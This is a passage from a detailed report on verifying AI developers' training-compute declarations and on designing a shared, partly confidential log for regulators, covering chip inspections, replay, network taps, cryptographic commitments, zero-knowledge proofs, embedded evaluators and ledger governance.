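The tenfold lie stands out, and A can no longer hide it by understating the model's parameters and training text in proportion, because A doesn't control the chip count. But A could probably understate the total by a quarter without being detected, which is enough to keep some models under a legal threshold.

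The same uncertainty can hide a second run. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector assume that declared work ran efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours it explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

If X assumes 50% efficiency, A's honest declaration of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations accounts for 13.3 million chip-hours, which leaves 3.5 million unexplained. A may have run at 40%, or it may have run at 50% and used the remaining time for a secret run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues report that efficiency can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software, so X needs good data on similar runs to narrow the gap.

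#### Power meters and cloud bills

Power meters can give X another estimate. If the chips used 4.2 × 10¹³ joules and tests show that they perform 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule on this kind of work, the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The first number is easy to measure, but the second changes with the chip's speed, its temperature and how often it fetches data from memory. The weather can affect it too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

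Chips may also repeat calculations because that is quicker than fetching a stored result. The repeats use power, but a compute declaration may count each calculation only once. X could look for more detailed evidence, such as whether power use rises and falls as expected for the declared work. Baker and colleagues list modelling of that kind among the unsolved problems.

A could try to fool all these checks by declaring too much. It might claim to have run the same job twice and use the spare chip-hours for something else, or submit code padded with calculations it never performed. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues consider padded code harder to detect.

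If A rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that computing providers might be able to verify how much compute a customer used without seeing anything proprietary. A training run has no receiving party, and the provider is the closest equivalent. It bills for chip-hours, so it has a financial reason not to undercount them, and A has a reason not to let it overcharge.

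A bill for 16.8 million chip-hours would expose the tenfold lie. But it wouldn't show whether A used them for training or for answering customers' questions. A developer that owns its data centres gets no bill. If the provider also invests in the developer, it may gain more from keeping quiet than from an accurate record. In these cases, inspectors need evidence of what the chips were doing.

### Snapshots and replay

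Shavit proposes that the chips themselves collect this evidence:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory to A's storage. The software hashes the copy and keeps the hash where A can't change it.
2. A saves a training transcript (the checkpoints and everything else needed to repeat the run) and gives the regulator a hash of it.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
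4. For each hash, A has to produce the transcript of the run that led to that snapshot. It does so inside a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so that its secrets stay there.
5. The cluster replays a few randomly chosen segments of the training, from one checkpoint to the next.

The snapshot ties the transcript to a physical chip. Without it, A could present a genuine transcript of a small run and not disclose the large one.

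The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If W is the checkpoint that A saved and W′ is the one the cluster calculates, the segment passes when the distance between them is below an agreed limit:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

That tolerance could let some forged transcripts pass. Researchers first developed replay so that a model's maker could prove ownership, and others then found ways to pass the test with a false transcript. Shavit explains that catching a dishonest developer is harder still, because the developer knows the real transcript and might use more computing power on a forgery than on the original run. In 2023 no method had been proven to withstand such an attack, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still described the defences as rules of thumb.

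Some precautions make forgery harder. If A must start every model from random numbers generated by a known procedure, it can't present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. The rules could also require A to log a hash of its data and settings before training begins. A would then have to commit to any false account without knowing when the chips would take their snapshots. Logging in advance works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

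The scheme also depends on secure chips. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each, based on figures in Baker and colleagues' report.

### Recording the traffic instead

Monitoring equipment outside the chips would avoid much of that expense. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep the timestamped records that financial rules require, and telephone companies use them for lawful interception.

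The taps would sit on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the regulator, while A kept the data. Later, X would pick some of the hashes at random, and A would have to supply the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre. The room would contain at least three small clusters: one that A trusts, one that X trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster would repeat the work and check it against the recorded traffic, and an answer would leave the room only if all three agreed.

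Validators on the AI log also have to agree, but they check only a declaration's signature, form and arithmetic, whereas these clusters would redo the computation. If A couldn't produce data matching a hash, it would fail the check outright. If the data matched but the clusters couldn't reproduce the work, X would still have to determine whether A had lied or the equipment had failed.

X wouldn't have to repeat much of the work. If a share p of the recorded work is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false piece is

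1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of detection is 95%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But 1% of a large data centre's work is still a lot of computing. For 20,000 chips running all year at 40% of their rated speed, it is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. To detect a false share of 0.1% with the same confidence, X would need about 3,000 checks. All these figures assume that checking a false piece always reveals that it is false.

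The design is better suited to models answering users than to models in training. A group of a few hundred chips can often answer users independently, and the text going in and out identifies the work. A training run may spread over a whole data centre, with chips constantly exchanging enormous amounts of numerical data. X would need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or much faster taps inside it. Cankaya lists as an open question whether passive taps work at those speeds.

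Exact recomputation is further along. Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding errors of a four-billion-parameter language model by recording details such as the type of chip and the number of requests processed together. That model is a hundredth the size of the 400-billion-parameter model in the AI log's example, and the demonstration covered only the model's answers, not its training.

### Runs that nobody declares

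All the checks on A's declaration start from an entry in the log. If A trains a second model and declares nothing, regulators could test every entry without finding it. Nuclear ledgers have the same limit. Sandia's prototype could show that a registered cylinder hadn't arrived, but it would not list an unregistered cylinder that somebody filled at an inspected plant.

An undeclared run can use chips that regulators know about or chips they don't. Inspectors can check known chips directly instead of starting from the log. If they find a snapshot on one of A's chips and A can't produce a transcript for it, they have found an undeclared run.

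How many chips would they have to inspect? Suppose regulators want to catch runs that pass 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and go on to 2.4 × 10²⁵. Only snapshots from the second half are incriminating, because before that A could have stopped within the limit. Shavit assumes that a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the second half takes

1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 139,000 chip-days

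If A spreads this over a year, it needs about 380 chips. Suppose A owns 100,000, so that 0.38% are involved. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.36% chance of holding incriminating evidence, and for a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need

log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.0036) ≈ 640 inspections a year

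That is fewer than one chip in 150. Using more chips for a shorter time wouldn't help A much, because more of its chips would then hold evidence.

Worldwide, the task is much larger. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million more powerful chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector carried out 1,000 of them, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023 alone, so the world's stock has probably passed ten million. Inspectors would then have to make more visits to catch a run of the same size, or concentrate on larger runs.

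Regulators may also have to exempt some chips from monitoring. Scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell that work from training. The snapshots would then cover only the chips that A agreed to have monitored.

#### Hidden chips and the people who run them

Random inspections can't find chips that aren't in the directory. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments couldn't identify. Factory monitoring would cover new chips, and satellite images or purchases of power equipment might reveal an undeclared data centre. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to one secret training run, particularly if their government told them to.

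People may be the best source of evidence here, because a large hidden cluster needs builders, maintenance staff, guards, suppliers and accountants as well as AI researchers, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three of their six layers of verification. The other three are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Each complete layer should be able to detect violations without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

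A regulator could start a whistleblower programme without new technology, but nobody knows how well one would work. A loyal team might keep a secret for years, and a government that ordered the training run could threaten anyone who talked. Rewards could also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that someone else can confirm.

| Method | State in the latest designs | Main gap |
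|---|---|---|
| Chip directory | Proposed | Chips sold before it starts |
| Cloud providers' records | Already exist for billing | Developers that own their data centres |
| Power measurements | Meters exist, but interpreting them is an open problem | Uncertain efficiency |
| Snapshots and replay | Designed, with known attacks on replay | Forged transcripts and insecure chips |
| Network taps with recomputation | Commercial taps exist, but the full system is a draft | Heavy traffic inside training clusters |
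| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible without new technology | Loyal or frightened staff |

In 2026 a regulator could therefore use chip counts and cloud bills to catch a large lie about a declared run, but it had no proven technical method for catching a small lie or a well-hidden run. Baker and colleagues expect cheating to get easier as chips improve and developers need less computing power for the same result. They would use verification mainly to watch the most advanced models while society prepares for what those models can do.

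A correct compute figure may also be less useful to regulators than it once was. Erben and colleagues say that the link between initial training compute and ability has weakened, because developers now also improve models with synthetic data and by letting them compute for longer before answering. Cankaya argues that regulators can learn little from total operations about whether a developer has followed rules on what a model may do. The fourth view can therefore be used as an argument against the compute declaration itself, since regulators might verify the figure and still miss the danger.

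### When nobody can check again

The fourth view is weakest once inspection is no longer possible. Finland is building a repository more than 400 metres underground that will take in spent fuel for about a century. Inspectors can measure a canister before burial but can't measure it again afterwards. From then on the records are nearly all they have, which was one of STUK's reasons for trying a shared ledger.

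A training run reaches that point as soon as A wipes the chips' memory for the next job. In 2028, X can't count the chips that were busy in March 2026 or read the meters again. It can use only what somebody measured at the time, and those measurements need protection from both A and X, since X might want to hide a failed inspection. An independently kept log would add a great deal of trust to a meter reading or a snapshot hash, but little to a figure that A reports without evidence.

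Such a log also makes lying riskier. If A has to commit to its transcript in 2026, it can't change it later to pass whatever test inspectors devise. Shavit suggests that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret for this reason, as the IAEA does. Under Cankaya's design, inspectors could also re-examine old records with newer software, so a false record from 2026 would have to pass the tests of 2028 or 2035.

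This works only if A still has the data, and each checkpoint may take up terabytes. To let inspectors replay a run, regulators would have to require A to keep its checkpoints and training data as well as its old compute forms, and they would have to treat a missing file as a failed check.

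## What others can check when the entries are secret

Seven parties protect the AI log because each can compare its copy with what another party presents. They can check most when they can read the entries, but developers have good reasons to keep those secret. Developer A's compute figures, data mixture and checkpoint dates would help developer B plan its next model. Governments also withhold information. If regulator X has tested whether A's model helps people make biological weapons, it won't want to send the results to regulators Y and Z, which answer to other governments.

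Lui, Sun and colleagues' *SoK: Blockchain-Based Decentralized AI (DeAI)*, a survey of projects that combine AI with blockchains, describes the same conflict between privacy and auditability. It says that resolving the conflict takes techniques beyond the ledger.

### Private channels

Hyperledger Fabric, the platform that SLAFKA ran on, offers private channels, which are separate ledgers that only some of the members can read. If A and X open a channel for A's declarations, B can't read the entries or confirm that they exist. Only A and X hold copies, so they can agree to rewrite the channel and no other member can outvote them.

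The number of channels also grows quickly, because each pair of developer and regulator needs its own. Four developers and three regulators need 4 × 3 = 12 channels. Regulator Y could not tell whether developer A had given regulator X the same figure. The service that orders entries for all the channels can normally read them, so a single body running it would see more than any regulator.

Fabric's private data collections are a better option for this log. A sends the full declaration only to X's computer, while all seven members store its hash. The other five can then confirm that A filed something on a certain date and that nobody has changed it since.

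### Commitments and guessing

The hash in that arrangement is a commitment, which A publishes now and can back up later by showing the data. A validator that sees only the hash can tell when it was recorded and that it has not changed since, but not what was hashed, which could be a blank page. The validators also can no longer compare A's compute figure with its parameters and training text before accepting the entry.

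But a commitment does stop A from giving X and Y different figures. If A later shows the declaration to both, each can hash it and compare the result with the same ledger entry. This works even if X and Y never discuss the figure.

A bare hash may not keep the figure secret, though. Suppose A reports compute in steps of 10²² operations, and B is confident that the total is no more than 10²⁶, which leaves 10,000 possible values. If x is the number of steps, A's true figure of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations gives x = 2,400, and A publishes H(x).

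B computes H(1), H(2), H(3) and so on, and finds a match on try 2,400. Trying all 10,000 values takes about a hundredth of a second on a computer that calculates a million hashes a second.

To prevent this, A chooses a secret random number r, 128 bits long, and publishes

c = H(r, x)

B now has to guess r as well as x, which takes up to

10⁴ × 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁴² tries

At a trillion tries a second, that would take about 10²³ years. A sends r and x privately to X, which recomputes c and checks it against the ledger. A needs a new random number for every entry. If A reused r, anyone who learned it when A opened one commitment could go back to guessing the others. A also has to keep each r for as long as the record matters. If A loses r, it can't prove what it declared, so the rules should treat a lost r like a missing file.

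#### What the size and timing of entries reveal

The length of a record can also leak what kind of event it describes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) addresses this by turning every event into the same number of fixed-length hashes and signing them together. Kao proves that finding two different events that fit one record would require a collision in the hash function.

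This proof covers changes to the record but not secrecy. Kao's construction hashes each field by a fixed public rule and does not itself add a random number, so B could still guess a compute figure stored alone in a field, as before. The AI log would need a separate random number for each field. These numbers would also let A reveal the completion date to everybody while showing the compute total only to regulators.

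The number and timing of records can still reveal information even when the records are all the same size. If A posts a commitment whenever it saves a checkpoint, its rivals can see when training starts, pauses and ends. A could instead post one root covering all of the day's entries at the same hour every day, even on days with no entries.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. With one, A could show B that a committed compute figure is below 10²⁶, or that it agrees with the committed numbers of parameters and tokens. This restores some of the checks that validators lose when they see only hashes.

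Some of these proofs need little more than a different kind of commitment. Let g and h be two public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how to write h as a power of g. A commits to each item in its compute total as

Cᵢ = g^(xᵢ) · h^(rᵢ)

where xᵢ is the amount and rᵢ is a random number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

C₁ · C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) · h^(r₁ + r₂)

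Suppose A's final run used 24 × 10²⁴ operations, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used 6 × 10²⁴, and synthetic data used 9 × 10²⁴. California's rule counts the first two, so A reveals that C₁ · C₂ contains 30 × 10²⁴. The EU recital counts all three, so A reveals to the Commission that C₁ · C₂ · C₃ contains 39 × 10²⁴. Both totals come from the same three commitments, so the two authorities know that the difference comes only from the accounting rule.

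A could cheat by committing to a negative amount, which would reduce the total. To prevent this, A adds a range proof, which shows that the hidden number lies between two limits. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) describes a proof of about 700 bytes that a number is between zero and 2⁶⁴. A large quantum computer could let a forger open these commitments to a different amount, so a log meant to last ten years should also contain an ordinary hash of the same items.

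These proofs are cheap because they concern a few numbers that A supplied. If A supplied false numbers, the proofs will still work.

#### Proving the training itself

A much stronger proof would show that a committed model came from running a stated training procedure on committed data, so B could check A's run without seeing the data or the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) does this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted. Producing it takes about 15 minutes per training step of 16 images.

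With images of 32 by 32 pixels, such a step involves roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. If the cost of proving grew in line with the amount of training, A's run would take

(2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹⁰) × 15 minutes ≈ 46 billion years

on one machine like the one in that test. Proof systems are improving quickly, so the 2024 speed is a poor guide to what is possible now. But even a millionfold improvement would leave 46,000 machine-years, or more than two years of work for 20,000 machines, compared with 35 days for the training.

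Researchers have reduced the computation needed mainly by proving less. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that a finished model is close to the best possible one, without retracing the training steps. This works for simple models whose best solution can be identified mathematically, which excludes large language models. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a language model to an approved dataset without proving every training step. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) covers the running of a model, not its training. Producing a proof takes under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

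A full proof of training would show how much computing that run required, but it would not reveal a discarded run or a second model that A trained in secret.

### Protected hardware

Chips can provide similar assurance with far less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the owner of the machine. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that gives the hash of the program it is running. A could train a model inside such an environment with a program that counts operations. B would receive a signed statement that this program had read the committed data, counted 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and produced the committed model.

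B can confirm the signature and, if A or a regulator has published the program's code, look up what the program does. B then has to trust the chip. All the attestations depend on the manufacturer's keys, so if one company made all of A's 20,000 chips, that company becomes a central operator, and the government with jurisdiction over it might be able to order it to make a false statement.

A also has the chips in its own building. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and could forge attestations with them. Protected hardware works best against outsiders and dishonest cloud staff, but the most likely attacker of the AI log owns the machine and can open it.

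*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring AI models in use. Of 20 methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement, 15 rely on technology that companies already sell or run. The paper rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself.

### A reader inside the company

The remaining option is to let a trusted person read everything and tell the others what they may know. AI companies began doing this on a larger scale in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. So Anthropic gives staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's, and METR publishes its results.

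OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

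The table combines these terms with the account of Anthropic's rules in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

| Arrangement | What the evaluator reads | What it may publish | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Its findings, without a company veto | Material in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
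| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

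Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

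One reader can examine confidential material from several rival companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none of them had to show those models to the other three. Developers A to D would want the same arrangement.

People without access learn the evaluator's conclusion and, if the contract allows, how much the company removed, which can leave them with very little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which depended on redacted material.

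### What commitments would add to an evaluator's access

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why it matters which version of a document people have read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

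The public knows about the difference because METR was allowed to describe it. With a shared log, readers could check some of this themselves:

1. Developer A hashes each paragraph of its private report with a separate random number, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and posts the root.
2. The evaluator reads the private report and checks it against the root.
3. A publishes the report. For each visible paragraph it supplies the text and the random number, and for each redacted one only the hash.
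4. Any reader recomputes the root.

If the root matches, the public text comes from the document that the evaluator read, and any paragraph A removed leaves a visible gap. A softened paragraph would not match, so A would have to mark it as a rewrite. Without the random numbers, a rival could work out some of the redacted text by guessing. If a redacted line said only that the speed-up was 1.97, for example, the rival could find it by trying all 201 values from 1.00 to 3.00.

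The evaluator could also post a commitment to its unredacted review. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms include no commitment that outsiders could hold. If outsiders held one, a court that obtained the review in 2028 could check whether it was the version Transluce delivered. OpenAI would have little reason to object, since a hash of the review combined with a secret random number reveals nothing about the findings.

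Commitments would also make it harder for A to prepare files specially for a visit. If A had posted 400 checkpoint commitments during training, the evaluator could pick 20 at random and ask A to open them. These assessments last only weeks or months, but a different evaluator could come years later and use the same commitments to check that A was presenting the same files.

A log can't widen the evaluator's access or improve its judgement. Someone who has read the original still has to judge whether a redaction is justified. For example, in a March 2026 review of a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and the reasons Anthropic gave.

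### Erasing and correcting a permanent record

The law can also require secrecy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have personal data erased. These rights would rarely affect compute declarations, because a figure such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ is not about a person. But a release record might name the engineer who approved the safety tests, and a training dataset might include somebody's blog.

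The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, and said that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply.

One response is to put encrypted data on the ledger and keep the key elsewhere. When the engineer's name must be deleted, A destroys the key, which makes all seven copies unreadable without altering a block. But nobody can prove that no copy of the key survives, and the encrypted name stays on seven machines, where someone could read it if the cipher is later broken.

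Keeping the name off the ledger and posting only a commitment to it is safer. A then deletes the name and the random number, leaving the other parties with 64 characters they can't link to anyone by guessing. Whether those characters still count as personal data may depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the person. X may have kept the name it received, so the duty to delete must cover X too.

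A new entry is enough to correct a compute figure, but it may not be enough to correct an error about a person if everyone can still read the old entry. In that case, A would have to add a commitment to the corrected text and delete the data behind the original commitment.

Every erasure removes something an auditor might need. If A deletes one blog post from a training dataset, the post's hash can stay in the Merkle tree, and X can still check all the other documents against the root. But X can no longer repeat the exact training run. A could also invent an erasure request to delete incriminating data. The rules could therefore require a privacy regulator to confirm the request and X to inspect the item before A deletes it, with both approvals recorded in the log.

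## One AI log under three designs, tested against the same abuses

Suppose the seven parties have agreed on what to keep secret and now have to choose among three designs for running the log. All three would record the same entries.

- In a hosted ledger, an agency, O, runs seven validators on its own machines, one in each party's name. O holds their keys, updates the software and controls membership. The parties read the log on O's website.
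- In a shared ledger, each party runs its own validator and holds its own key. Five of the seven have to approve every block, and also every new member and rule change. The four developers therefore can't vote a regulator out, as they could under Besu's default rule.
- With witnessed logs, each developer runs its own log and signs the roots. The regulators download entries as they appear, and accept a root only if five of seven outside witnesses, such as universities and courts, have recently signed it.

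The table tests each design against the same seven events. "Prevents" means the abuse fails. "Exposes" means it succeeds, but an injured party can prove it to an outsider. O is in regulator X's country.

| Event | Hosted ledger | Shared ledger | Witnessed logs | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A alters an old figure | Neither, if O helps A | Prevents | Exposes | Who can produce five signatures |
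| Regulators X and Y see different histories | Exposes, but only if they compare | Prevents | Prevents | At most two dishonest validators or witnesses |
| X's government orders its agency to cut off regulator Z | Neither | Prevents | Prevents, if another reader shares its copy | How many sources of the log that government controls |
| Three parties collude | Prevents, unless O is one of them | Exposes a split, but not a stoppage | Prevents, unless all three are witnesses | Whether the three have votes |
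| The log's keeper refuses X's finding against A | Neither | Prevents, unless three parties block it | Neither | Who decides what goes in |
| A logs a false figure | Neither | Neither | Neither | Whether inspectors have outside evidence |
| A never logs a run | Neither | Neither | Neither | Whether inspectors have outside evidence |

The hosted ledger does badly on the first three events because O can sign for everybody. If O helps A replace the 2026 figure, the parties can expose the change only if one of them saved the old block.

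With witnessed logs, A owns the server, so it can overwrite the figure. But the honest witnesses have saved later roots and will refuse to sign the new root. A would need five dishonest witnesses, or three if it had also kept two honest ones out of date since before the 2026 entry. To show what the figure used to be, the regulators would need the copy they downloaded.

The order to cut off Z works best against the hosted ledger. O revokes Z's login and can call it a technical fault, as Moscow's officials did when observers lost their node. In the shared ledger, X can only disconnect its own machine from Z's, and Z still gets every block from the other five parties. With witnessed logs, the government could order the developers in its country to stop serving Z. Z could then get the entries from Y and check them against the signed roots without having to trust Y. This wouldn't work for entries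 Y has promised to keep confidential.

The hosted ledger does best against three colluding members because its members have no real power. Even if A, B and C agree, they can't change a block on O's machines. In the shared ledger, they can split the history if they keep the honest parties apart, or stop the log by not voting. With witnessed logs, the developers and regulators have no votes to misuse, and A can't split its log with the help of only two witnesses. But three witnesses who refuse to sign can hold up all four logs.

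### When a log refuses an entry

Suppose X counts A's chips, concludes that A's compute figure is too low and submits that finding to the log. O could drop the finding. With witnessed logs, the finding would go into A's own log, and A could leave it out. The parties could fix this by giving the regulators their own log, which the same witnesses would check.

Three parties would have to withhold their votes from every block containing the finding to keep it out of the shared ledger. The others would have trouble proving who was to blame, because withholding a vote leaves no signed record.

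*Accountable Liveness* (2025) shows that validators can sometimes turn a record of missing votes into proof against particular members. It also proves that no method can do this once the network is too unreliable or too many validators are dishonest. *Vigil* (2026) deals with validators that selectively stay silent, as A's friends would here. Shamis and colleagues suggested also sending the entry to a court, which could blame the validators if no receipt arrived by a deadline.

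The EU's network, EBSI, has a rule for demoting validators that doesn't require proof of intent. Under the European Commission's *EBSI Service Level Agreement* (2023), a validator that falls below 70% of the average number of block signatures has a day to recover before it faces demotion. Three parties that rejected only the blocks containing X's finding might stay above that threshold, particularly if the other members soon stopped resubmitting the finding.

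### False figures and missing runs

All three designs perform the same against false and missing entries, because none of them lets regulators see A's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a training run that a data centre has verifiably reported. If every model has a match, a large unreported run is less likely. Any of the three logs could hold these reports.

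The comparison depends on data centres being able to produce such reports. It also misses unreleased models. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that inspecting public AI products would not reveal a private system used for disinformation or cyberattacks.

### Identifying the parties that signed two histories

If two conflicting blocks come from the same round of voting, every party that signed both is guilty.

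But if the leader changed between the two blocks, comparing their signatures can implicate an honest party. Suppose A, B and C are dishonest and the network is slow.

1. The validators vote on a block with A's declaration of 2.4 × 10²⁵. A, B, C, D and X send commit votes, but only X receives all five and adds the block.
2. The round times out. Y, the next leader, collects round-change messages from A, B, C, Z and itself. A, B and C should report the first block but leave it out.
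3. A gives Y a second declaration, for 2.4 × 10²⁴. Y proposes a block containing it and attaches the five messages.
4. D voted for the first block, but none of the attached messages mentions it, so the rules let D switch. A, B, C, D and Y commit to the new block.

Four parties have now signed both blocks, although D followed the rules. Sheng and colleagues' method for Castro and Liskov's protocol compares the signatures on the first block with the round-change messages. A, B and C signed the first block and then concealed it. D's name isn't on any of the five messages, so the comparison clears D. Y attached those messages to its proposal, so a court could get them from any honest party that received the proposal.

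Small details of a protocol can determine how many culprits this kind of comparison finds. Sheng and colleagues examined three versions of HotStuff, a related protocol that sends fewer messages. In one version, every vote includes the round number of the latest certificate (a bundle of votes) that the leader's proposal relied on. One honest validator's records are then enough to identify three culprits out of seven. If votes contain only a hash of the certificate, investigators need records from three honest validators, which is all of them if four are dishonest. If votes contain neither, investigators can prove at most one party guilty. All three versions are equally safe while no more than two validators are dishonest, so the AI parties could easily choose one that exposes fewer culprits without noticing.

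Message authentication codes can't prove who cast a vote, because the receiver shares the sender's key and could have forged the vote. Some protocols tolerate two faulty validators out of five by assuming that messages always arrive on time. Sheng and colleagues proved that these protocols can expose at most one culprit, even if every honest validator hands over its records.

Ledgers designed to use fewer resources often run on Raft or Paxos, which tolerate machines that crash but not machines that send false messages. According to *CFT-Forensics* (2023), a single malicious node can break agreement among the nodes in such a system. The paper proposes changes to both protocols so that an audit can identify at least one node that broke the protocol and prove that it did.

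With witnessed logs, the main suspect is easier to identify because A signs every root. If one log has eight entries and the other nine, an auditor recomputes the root of the longer log's first eight entries and compares it with the shorter log's root. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a witness that signs a root states that it checked the root for consistency, so if they don't match, any witness that signed both logs' roots has also made a false statement.

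A signature shows which key was used, not who used it, so signatures in the hosted ledger would incriminate the seven parties instead of O. Even where each party holds its own key, a court in 2028 would need to know which keys were valid in 2026. Shamis and colleagues' prototype records every change to members and their keys in the ledger itself, so an auditor can still assign blame after a member has left.

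### What the parties would pay and do

AWS's *Amazon Managed Blockchain for Hyperledger Fabric pricing* gives an example of a hosted ledger where a member with two nodes pays $1.93 an hour. That is about $16,900 a year, or $118,000 for seven members. The price includes the shared parts of the network, so the parties need few technical staff of their own.

Running a shared ledger takes mostly staff time. EBSI's handbook, the European Commission's *Node Operators Operational Book (NOOB)* (2022), requires a recognised security certificate and, for each live node, a fairly modest machine with eight virtual processors and 64 GB of memory. The service agreement requires a validator to be available 99% of the time, which allows about seven hours of unplanned downtime in a 30-day month. An operator has two hours to restore a failed validator before EBSI demotes it, four hours to correct slow responses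 to governance requests, 24 hours to install required software versions and 48 hours to change firewall settings.

Those rules imply staff on call at nights and weekends in all seven organisations. The AI parties could relax them, since a log with a few declarations a year can wait until the next working day. The cost of building the system would be harder to avoid. Ledger Insights' *The cost of enterprise blockchain membership*, an older study of four business consortia, found an average investment of $1.2 million per member, though that money paid for whole commercial products.

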